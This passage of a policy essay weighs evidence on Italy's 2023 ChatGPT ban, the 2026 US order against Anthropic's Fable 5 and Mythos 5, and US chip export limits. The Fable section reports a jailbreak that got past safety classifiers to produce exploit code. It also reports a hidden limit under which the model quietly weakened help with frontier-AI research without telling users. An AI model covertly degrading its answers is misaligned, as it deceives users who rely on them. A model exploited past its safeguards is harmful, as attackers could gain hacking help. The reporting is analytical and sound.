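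Knowledge sharing doesn't fit the on-and-off pattern. It barely fell when Italians lost ChatGPT, but then rose well above its pre-ban level. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that the tool freed up time that developers spent helping each other. But Italians had ChatGPT in March too, and it should have freed up the same time then. The largest weekly rise, 21%, came in the week of 13–19 May, when France had a public holiday on Thursday. A long weekend in France could make Italians look busier by comparison, though code contributions showed no similar jump that week.

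Among the newest quarter of users, productivity fell by 15.2% during the ban and was still 8.5% below its old level in the four weeks afterward, though the second figure is significant only at the 10% level. This may be carryover, an effect that persists after a measure has ended, and Bonabi and colleagues read it as a lasting disruption to beginners' work. The low output after access returned cannot confirm that reading, because an unrelated decline among Italian beginners would also have kept their output low in May.

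### Why studies of the same ban disagree

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compared with | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period for the main result | Two working days before, two after | Four working days before, four after | Eight weeks before, four during, four after |
| Main outcome | Any release that day | Any productive work that day | Number of contributions that week |
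| All users | No overall estimate; releases halved among users with an organisation | No significant effect | Down 6.4% |
| Newer users | No significant effect | Up about 10% at first | Down 15.2% |

Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the length of the studies. Programmers work in cycles of design, coding and testing, so a few days of data may show little. But study length cannot fully explain the disagreement. When Bonabi and colleagues used only the first week of the ban, they found an even larger fall of 8.7%, while Kreitmeir and Raschky found nothing over nearly the same days.

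The two studies measure different outcomes, which could account for some of the gap. Suppose a developer used to make ten contributions on Monday and none for the rest of the week, but now makes two a day from Monday to Wednesday. This counts as a rise in the 2024 study, because the developer is active on three days instead of one, but as a fall in the 2025 study, because contributions drop from ten to six. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their results stay broadly the same when they count actions, so the choice of outcome is probably not the main reason either.

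The studies also group users differently. The "less experienced" users in the 2024 study are the newer half of all accounts, while the "novices" in the 2025 study are the newest quarter. Kreitmeir and Raschky dropped each of their comparison countries in turn and their result changed little, but they never used Portugal. Easter affects their result more than the longer study's, because the week before Easter is their entire "after" period but only one of the longer study's four ban weeks.

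Evasion makes the estimates harder to interpret, and the two teams disagree about which rival tools Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the chatbots Claude and Bard were still accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's European launch to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, both after the ban. Their account looks right, since Bertomeu and colleagues also give July for Bard.

GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, kept working in Italy during the ban. To see whether developers had switched to it, Bonabi and colleagues compared projects in languages that Copilot fully supported with projects in other languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% in the first group and 8.5% in the second. Switching could explain the smaller drop in the first group, but the difference between the groups is well within the margin of error.

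Their check for VPNs is weaker. They argue that few people would have had time to set one up in the first week, so a similar result for that week means that VPNs did not matter much. But the search data from Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that interest in VPNs was highest on the first working day and faded by Thursday, so many developers who wanted a VPN may already have had one that week.

Estimating how much ChatGPT helped programmers requires correcting for evasion of the ban, because the figures include people who never lost access. No correction is needed to estimate the harm this ban did, since evasion was part of how it worked in practice.

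The most plausible estimate is a loss of a few percent of coding activity for four weeks. Whether beginners lost or gained is unsettled.

### Share prices and analysts

Bertomeu and colleagues tried to measure the ban's cost through the stock market. They matched 228 Italian companies with 228 similar ones elsewhere in Europe and looked at the industries most exposed to ChatGPT, such as information and professional services. During the ban, exposed Italian companies underperformed by about 9%. Washington University's business school publicised the finding in a press release, *A cautionary tale* (Savat, 2023), under a headline that the ban hurt "businesses, economy".

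The 9% estimate adds together two gaps between more and less exposed companies. During those weeks, the more exposed companies did about 4% worse in Italy and 4.7% better elsewhere in Europe. The estimate therefore does not mean that these shares fell by 9%, and more than half of it comes from relative gains outside Italy. Bertomeu and colleagues also found no significant change in the value of the Italian market as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a headline about the economy.

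Four weeks without ChatGPT could not alone have lowered share prices so much. If investors value a company at 15 times its yearly profit, even losing a full month's profit would reduce its value by only 1/180, or about 0.6%. Either investors expected much longer restrictions, or something else moved the shares.

The return of ChatGPT provides a second test of whether the ban caused the fall in exposed companies' shares, which showed no notable recovery in the following two months. Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that the ban had damaged confidence in the future of such companies in Italy. That would be an announcement effect, caused by fear of later rules. This is possible, but the shares would also have failed to recover if something other than the ban had caused the fall.

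The journal version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), has a different focus, and its abstract does not mention the fall in share prices. It compares financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who cover the same Italian company, so news about the company should affect both groups. During the ban, the analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts, and forecasts became less accurate. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened, a sign that the market was working less smoothly.

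None of the GitHub studies observe whether a developer was using ChatGPT, but Bertomeu and colleagues ran analysts' reports through tools that detect AI-written text and found that AI use in Italy dropped during the ban. The harm was also greater among analysts whose earlier reports had looked AI-assisted. Italian holidays might explain a general dip in forecasts in April, but they would not explain why those analysts were affected more.

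### Measuring the cost and measuring the aim

All these results concern the harm the ban did or the value of ChatGPT. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Consumer Reviews* (Gu and Spann, 2025) used the same four weeks to study how many product reviews people write. None of these studies measures whether Italians' personal data became safer or whether fewer young children used ChatGPT.

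The available data probably explain much of this. GitHub keeps a public, time-stamped record of what programmers do, and stock exchanges publish prices every day. No comparable record shows how many eleven-year-olds are talking to a chatbot.

Bertomeu told Savat that regulators should base policy on careful cost-benefit analysis, and that the Italian data show what can go wrong when they don't. But the data cover only the ban's costs. *Unpopular Policies, Ineffective Bans* (2024), a conference paper, also notes that access returned once OpenAI complied with the authority's demands. A ban that fails to keep people off a website can still make the owner change the site.

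The order's immediate aim was to stop OpenAI from processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked Italian IP addresses within a day, so while the order lasted it largely achieved this, at least for new conversations by people without a VPN. It did nothing about personal data that OpenAI had already used in training, because the same models kept running in other countries.

The authority also wanted OpenAI to change its practices, and within four weeks OpenAI added age checks and a right to object. OpenAI needed the authority's approval to return to Italy, so the ban very probably brought these changes forward. Without the ban, OpenAI might still have made similar changes later in the year, because France, Spain and Germany announced their own investigations between 11 and 24 April. But those regulators may have acted because Italy had acted first.

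Comparing Italy with France can show how losing ChatGPT affected coding, because the French kept access to it. The same comparison would not work for privacy, because users across Europe were to get more rights, according to the announcement of ChatGPT's return. If French users gained the same protections as Italians, a difference-in-differences study would find no effect on privacy, even if the ban had improved it in both countries.

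The end of the ban is also more useful for measuring the ban's side effects, such as any loss of coding output, than for measuring whether it protected privacy. Italy lifted the ban because OpenAI made concessions, such as age checks, that have little bearing on how much code Italians write, so the timing was close to random with respect to coding. For privacy the reversal was endogenous, because Italy lifted the ban in response to an improvement in privacy itself.

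Changes in OpenAI's practices are only an intermediate outcome, because they may not protect people. An age check protects children only if it stops those who lie about their age. The right to object helps only people who know about it and use it, and objecting does not remove what a model has already learned. To assess whether people were better protected, a study would need figures such as the number of under-13s using ChatGPT before and after April 2023, or the share of users who opted out of training.

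### The fine and its annulment

The authority kept investigating after ChatGPT returned. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month information campaign. Besides the complaints about training data, transparency and age checks, it accused OpenAI of failing to notify the authority of the March 2023 data leak and of never running the campaign it had ordered in April 2023.

On 18 March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma annulled the decision because the wrong regulator had made it. Under the GDPR, a company with a single base in the EU normally answers to that country's regulator on cross-border matters. Ireland's regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Italian authority had opened formal proceedings. The authority argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then, and it had sent Ireland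 only the part of the case about continuing violations. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland.

This was the first of OpenAI's ten objections, and the court did not consider the other nine, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken the law. The annulment has a likelihood ratio of about 1, because the court would have reached the same result whether or not OpenAI had broken the law.

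The ruling concerned only the decision of November 2024, so it does not discredit the 2023 ban either. The court accepted that the authority had been entitled to open its case in January 2024. Ireland had not yet become the lead regulator at the time of the ban.

The fine is weak evidence in the other direction. It shows that the authority still believed OpenAI had broken the rules, but the same authority had imposed the ban, so the fine doesn't independently confirm its judgment.

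The accusation about the campaign is more relevant to how the ban worked. The campaign's deadline was 15 May, seventeen days after ChatGPT came back. If the authority is right, OpenAI made changes while ChatGPT was blocked in Italy but neglected a demand that fell due after the block was lifted. That would suggest that the block gave the authority much of its power over OpenAI, and that lifting it before the last deadline gave up some of that power. However, OpenAI contested the accusation, and the court left it undecided along with the rest.

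## The eighteen-day US restriction on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off access to two new models from Anthropic, the American company that makes the chatbot Claude. It withdrew the order eighteen days later, after Anthropic made concessions. Italy's regulator also lifted its restriction after a company made concessions, but the US government's aims were less clear. Officials gave several reasons for the order, and whether it succeeded depends on which one is treated as its aim.

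### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations to defend systems against hackers.

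Two days later Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past some of Fable's safeguards. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the problem. The NSA replied that the safeguards could be stripped away, WIRED reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

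Anthropic kept the models running. At 5:21 that afternoon, it received an order to deny access to both models to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. It could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone that night.

On 26 June the department let US organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

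Nobody tested the ban as the department wrote it, because Anthropic's shutdown also cut off Americans. The R Street Institute argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that no company could have complied any other way. AI companies don't ask customers for their nationality, and an American could forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

### How a safety classifier works

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests to a model or the model's answers and blocks any it classifies as dangerous. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards.

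Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To illustrate the effect on harmless requests with invented numbers, suppose that one coding request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a classifier blocks 99% of the dangerous requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 dangerous ones and about 10,000 harmless ones.

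The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much it unlocks. Some jailbreaks only get answers to requests inside the safety margin, others unlock one harmful behaviour, and a "universal" jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Security teams use such code to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can use it too.

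### The dispute over the bypass

The order cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, instead stressed the jailbreak, saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). Sacks also claimed that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

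The best argument for the government's position is that Fable is dangerous if people can easily get past its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself had judged the version without strict safeguards too dangerous for general release.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was minor. In its tests, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law.

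Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read Amazon's findings, said they showed ordinary defensive work. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026).

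Anthropic's tests are good evidence that what Amazon obtained was nothing special, but weaker evidence about what else someone might obtain by similar means, which was the subject of the NSA's warning. The newsletter mtslive, in *Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, notes that Mythos and a specialised version of GPT-5.5 seem far ahead of other models on other tests, especially those involving long attacks that a model carries out by itself. A jailbreak that gave access to those abilities would be serious even if the first examples were trivial.

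The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested Fable's safeguards from before and after the order. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agree that both sets are "extraordinarily strong". That supports Anthropic's view that the original safeguards were sound. But officials had reportedly told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders have to rely on Anthropic's summary.

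### Three aims and three tests

| Possible aim | What would show success | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent misuse during the ban | Fewer attacks than if Fable had stayed available | Almost none |
| Force better safeguards | A safer model than Anthropic would have offered without the order | A new classifier, with disputed benefits |
| Establish the government's authority | Companies submit models for review that they would otherwise have released without it | Promises from Anthropic, and officials' statements |

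#### Preventing misuse

Eighteen days without a known attack would be almost no evidence of whether the ban achieved its first aim. If serious attacks came once every two months on average, as in the earlier example, there would be about a 74% chance of seeing none in eighteen days even without a ban. Fable had been public for only three days before the order, so there is no earlier rate to compare with. Victims may also take months to discover an attack, or never learn which model the attackers used.

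Attackers also had other models. Michael Aaron Cody concluded in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), published two days after Fable's return, that the order did little for national security because GPT-5.5 offered the same broad capability. He cites a British government test in which GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. An earlier Mythos model succeeded more often, so the ban may have denied attackers some capability for complex attacks, but it made no difference for the simpler tasks in Amazon's report.

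The ban may have only delayed an attacker who wanted Fable in particular, because people expected it to end within weeks. While it was in force, prediction markets put the chance of Fable's return before 1 July at around 70%, according to The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers*. The ban also stopped defenders from using either model to find flaws in their own software, so it could have made attacks more likely overall.

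Intermediate outcomes would be more useful than a count of attacks. Officials reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. If they know which group it was, they could check whether it lost access on 12 June and what it used next. Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access with the company.

#### Forcing better safeguards

During the restriction, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still give some information in a very small fraction of cases, but too little to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often, or what share of attempts to use the technique had succeeded before.

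The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't measure how well Fable would withstand a new one. Even for that technique, the benefit is doubtful. When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration in Anthropic's tests. The user may therefore learn much the same thing from a different model. The classifier would matter more if the technique could have been extended to abilities that only the newest model has.

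Moussouris thinks the change did harm. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, written after the controls ended, she argues that coding and debugging are the daily work of defence and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. She adds that other American companies now feel pressure to make their own safeguards oversensitive to avoid being singled out by the government. Her argument about incentives is plausible, but she gives no figures for how much the new classifier slows defenders. To judge the harm, we would need to know how many more harmless requests the classifier blocks and how often Opus 4.8 does the job just as well.

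Whether the order caused the fix depends on what Anthropic would have done without it. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, and fixing it made Fable more annoying to use. The scale Anthropic has since proposed for rating jailbreaks gives a low score for capability gain to any jailbreak that gives users nothing beyond what weaker models offer. If Sacks is right that Amodei refused a fix, Anthropic would probably have made this one much later, or not at all. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak was minor, a quick fix was still unlikely without the order, because the company had little reason to hurry.

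Anthropic was already working on safeguards before the order. In the month before the release, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers assigned to them. It also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks. When the controls ended, it promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, share information about jailbreaks quickly and put more staff and computing power into joint research. It says these commitments combine new proposals with existing work, some of it nearly two years old, so crediting the order with all of them would exaggerate its effect.

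A milder measure might have achieved as much. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Officials could have given Anthropic a week to act and issued the order only if it missed the deadline. Judging whether the order deserves credit for the new classifier means comparing it with that option as well as with doing nothing.

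#### Establishing authority

A government can also impose a restriction as leverage, to get something in return for lifting it. Lifting it early is then part of the plan, whereas lifting a ban meant to prevent misuse ends the protection. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks" and to work with the government on protocols, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Some officials seem to have wanted deference as well. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking said the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix".

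Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and had not needed review by other departments. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" (S&P Global, 2026). This is the clearest official statement that the order might influence companies other than Anthropic.

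It is hard to tell whether the restriction has made companies more willing to share models with the government before release. On 2 June, ten days before the restriction, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for companies to do this up to 30 days ahead. A company that shares its next model might therefore have done so without the restriction. Better evidence would be a company that declined to take part before 12 June and agreed soon afterwards, for no other obvious reason.

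The legal authority for the order is less settled than Kessler's reply suggests. Rozenshtein finds its basis plausible but doubts that using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly argues that the model stays on servers in the United States and only access to its abilities crosses the border. The government showed that it would use export controls in this way and that Anthropic would comply, but it did not establish that the law allows this use.

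Using leverage has drawbacks that might appear only later. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned that AI companies could become less open with the government about their models. If companies hide problems they would once have reported, the order could weaken oversight even while more of them formally take part in it. European politicians also cited the shutdown as a reason to stop depending on American AI.

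### The hidden limit on AI research

Anthropic had reversed one of its own measures on Fable shortly before the government's order. It had disclosed in Fable's system card, the technical document released with the model, that Fable would detect requests for help developing frontier language models and make its help less effective without telling the user. Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up AI development. Critics suspected that it also wanted to avoid helping its competitors.

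Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* on 11 June, two days after the release, that Anthropic had apologised after an outcry and promised to make the limit visible. Fable would now pass such requests to Opus 4.8 and tell the user each time. Anthropic explained that users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, so a robust one takes longer to build. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, with few false alarms, and Anthropic had chosen one to release the model quickly.

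Nobody measured whether the hidden limit slowed anyone's research. Researchers who received a poor answer could not tell whether the limit had caused it, and a few days would have been too short to see an effect on the pace of AI development. Results from the visible version won't show what the hidden one did, because users can respond differently to the two. A user who sees that Fable has declined a request can rephrase it or switch to a rival model, but one who doesn't know that an answer was weakened may rely on it.

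Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the limit. Willison welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### Objections and evidence

A government or company may reverse a measure because it found that the measure doesn't work, or because people objected. Only the first kind of reversal is evidence that the measure was ineffective. People objected to the hidden limit after reading about it, and they would have objected just as strongly whether or not it slowed dangerous research. Their protest is therefore almost no evidence about whether the limit worked (a likelihood ratio of about 1). It does show that Anthropic misjudged what its users would accept, which matters to anyone considering another hidden limit.

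The security leaders objected in their letter that other models could do what Amazon had got Fable to do, and Anthropic's tests confirmed this. That weakens the case that the order prevented misuse, regardless of how many people signed the letter. The complaint that the government was punishing a company it disliked may be fair, but it doesn't show whether the order stopped any attacks.

The government's reversal is harder to classify. Lutnick said the department had withdrawn the controls after evaluating the risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If officials lifted the order because they thought the danger had fallen, the reversal was endogenous, and fewer attacks after 1 July would not be evidence that the ban had been pointless. But officials were also under pressure from security experts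 and worried allies, and a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry.

Cody takes the reversal as a sign that the ban was hard to sustain while similar models were available. That may be right, but a government that had got the concessions it wanted would also have lifted the ban. One small clue is that Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, returned first, for organisations the government had approved. The new classifier for Fable cannot explain that step, which depended on who would use the model. The government lifted the ban entirely four days later. Knowing when CAISI finished testing the new safeguards would help explain that decision, because officials cannot have relied on the results if they decided before seeing them.

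## US limits on AI chip sales to China

The US government's order against Anthropic's models was an attempt to control who could use a finished AI system, while its limits on chip sales to China restrict the hardware needed to build one. The chip limits have had gaps from the start, and the government has repeatedly tightened and loosened them since October 2022. In early 2025, many commentators declared them a failure because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a model close to the best American ones. There is now enough evidence to check that claim at each step by which blocking chip sales could weaken Chinese models.

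### What the limits are for

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of them. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg described the October 2023 rules as a way to stop China from buying or making chips that could give its military an advantage. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a wider effort to limit Chinese companies' computing power for frontier models, including civilian ones.

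Some people who worry about AI safety support the limits for a different reason. If the leading companies are well ahead, they can spend months testing a dangerous model, or hold it back, without a rival overtaking them. Chips are also easier to control than ideas because few factories can make the best ones, so a government can attach conditions to their sale. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have done this worldwide by letting buyers get large numbers of chips if they accepted certain safety and security measures.

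A US lead in AI makes AI safer only if the companies that hold it use the extra time to be cautious, and they may instead use it to develop AI faster. The chip limits may also make China less willing to negotiate about AI risks.

These aims call for different evidence. Judging the military aim requires knowing which chips and models the Chinese armed forces have, and little of that is public. The safety argument depends on how many months Chinese models are behind the leading American ones. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify them, so the gap also indicates how soon an ability reaches people who can remove the safeguards.

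### Four years of tightening and loosening

The Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), issued its first broad rule on 7 October 2022. It required a licence for chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its best chip, the H100, with links slow enough that Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the test for link speed, which ended those sales. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has far less processing power but fast memory, so it is better suited to running models than to training them.

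In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and on more chipmaking equipment.

The AI diffusion rule followed in January 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told exporters they would not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. In May the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so its main provisions never applied. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes the guidance the bureau issued instead, which included warning signs that a buyer might be diverting chips to China.

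Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply Chinese-owned companies outside China. The withdrawal also made this requirement ambiguous, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), and the bureau confirmed only on 31 May 2026 that it still applied. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, stresses that the requirement was in force throughout. Some exporters may have ignored it for about a year because they misunderstood what the government had suspended.

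The government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and three months later assured Nvidia that it could resume them (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its blacklist to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. About six weeks later, it suspended the extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales, but would now consider each application separately. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to US customers, and buyers had to screen anyone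 who used the chips remotely. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) doubts that anyone can verify such conditions inside China, where buyers can redirect chips after import or hide behind shell companies.

The table shows how much the limits varied in strength. The last column compares processing speed with the H100's and doesn't account for differences in memory or in the links between chips.

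| Period | Best Nvidia chip that a Chinese company could legally import | Speed compared with the H100 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to October 2023 | H800 | About the same |
| November 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | About 15% |
| April to July 2025 | Weaker chips only | Below 15% |
| July 2025 to January 2026 | H20, with a licence | About 15% |
| From January 2026 | H200, with a licence | About the same |

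This is only the legal route into China. A Chinese company could also rent chips abroad from a non-Chinese owner. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed International built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

The government moved to restrict this in November 2026, amid a scandal over Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply any data centre that provides Chinese-owned companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H200s. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, with exceptions for US companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese-owned companies on that scale have until 17 February 2027 to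 get a licence. The rule also formally repealed most of the AI diffusion rule, which the government had stopped enforcing eighteen months earlier.

Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, says the Bureau of Industry and Security did not want to act. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and McGuire takes this unusual wording as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted to the end.

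The department then blacklisted Megaspeed and six affiliates, but this may leave a loophole for less powerful chips (Shilov, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*). On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies renting out its advanced chips would have to verify their users' identities and locations (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings*).

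### From a blocked sale to a weaker model

If the limits reduce Nvidia's chip sales to Chinese companies, those companies should end up with less computing power, then train weaker models, then fall further behind. Each step has its own delay. The estimates below are rough.

| Link | What happens | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Fewer chips reach Chinese users | Up to 12 months, if buyers have stockpiled |
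| Computing power | Chinese companies fall behind rivals that keep adding chips | About 12 months for a large shortfall |
| Training | Developers run fewer experiments and smaller training runs | 6 to 12 months |
| Capability gap | The weaker models come out and people test them | About 3 months |

The second lag exists because a ban on sales doesn't remove chips that a company already has. Suppose two companies each own 10,000 chips, and one doubles its stock every year while the other can't buy any more. After one year the second company has half as many chips as the first, and after three years it has an eighth as many.

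The lags add up to 21 to 39 months, so the rule that took effect in November 2023 should have reached its full effect on models sometime between August 2025 and February 2027.

### What DeepSeek showed in January 2025

DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. Raschka (2026) later calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best American models had reached the same level only 130 days earlier. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for V3, the model it built R1 on, cost less than $6 million. Investors wondered whether AI companies still needed so many expensive chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day.

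DeepSeek said that it trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for a total of about 2.79 million chip-hours, or 57 days. It has not published the purchase dates. Nvidia began selling the H800 in China in early 2023, and the October 2023 rule ended those sales, so any legal purchase must have been made within those months. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had also acquired about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100 chips before the first rule. The $6 million training figure excludes the cost of buying the chips and of the research before the final run.

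A US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had large numbers of H100s, which the United States had never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. If the official was right, some of DeepSeek's success reflects poor enforcement.

The 2022 rule was badly designed for its purpose because it let Chinese companies buy chips that were almost as good for training as the banned ones. If DeepSeek mainly used legal H800s, a year of such sales was enough for it to train a strong model. In that case, its success doesn't show that a company with far fewer chips would have done as well, because the rule did not keep the chips from DeepSeek.

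R1's release provides almost no evidence about whether the 2023 rule worked. The rule's effect should have appeared 21 to 39 months after it came into force, but R1 came out after only fourteen months. A strong Chinese model in January 2025 was about equally likely whether or not the rule would eventually work, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

DeepSeek's own account is some evidence that the limits made its work harder. Its engineers wrote special software to get around the H800's slow links, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. But this can also support the opposite conclusion, since the shortage may have pushed DeepSeek towards more efficient methods, which it then published.

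### Has "too early" expired?

In early 2025, defenders of the limits told critics to wait. That was a fair reply at the time, and it implied that the gap would widen as American companies added chips that Chinese companies could not buy. By December 2026, the 2023 rule was 37 months old, near the end of the range.

Most measures do not show the gap widening as predicted. Raschka measures an open-weight model's lag at release as the number of days since a public proprietary model first matched or beat its score on an index of many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026, about half of R1's 130 days. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, with a score of 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, and its lag, counted to that day, had grown to 93 days.

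The gap between US and Chinese AI models grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese release, then drops. It is smallest on launch day, so a critic of the chip limits who measures it then will find a smaller gap than a supporter who waits a month. An average over many releases is more informative. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average since January 2026. Another Epoch AI estimate is three months.

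The choice of tests affects the measured gap more than the choice of day. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. The study also found that the gap was smallest around R1's release, which suggests that it widened afterwards. *How far behind is open-source AI?* found nearly the reverse. It measured a peak gap of almost 10 months with DeepSeek's V3 in December 2024, which later fell to between 2 and 3.5 months. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so a trend drawn from that winter can show the gap growing or shrinking, depending on which model is the starting point.

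It is therefore nearly too late to defend the 2023 rule by arguing that its effects have not had time to appear. A defender can still make the separate argument that the government never fully applied the limits. As with Japan's easing, that argument needs evidence from an intermediate outcome, in this case the number of restricted chips that reached Chinese users. If the same lags apply to the November 2026 rule, its effect on models should not appear before August 2028.

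### How large a shortage would a three-month gap imply?

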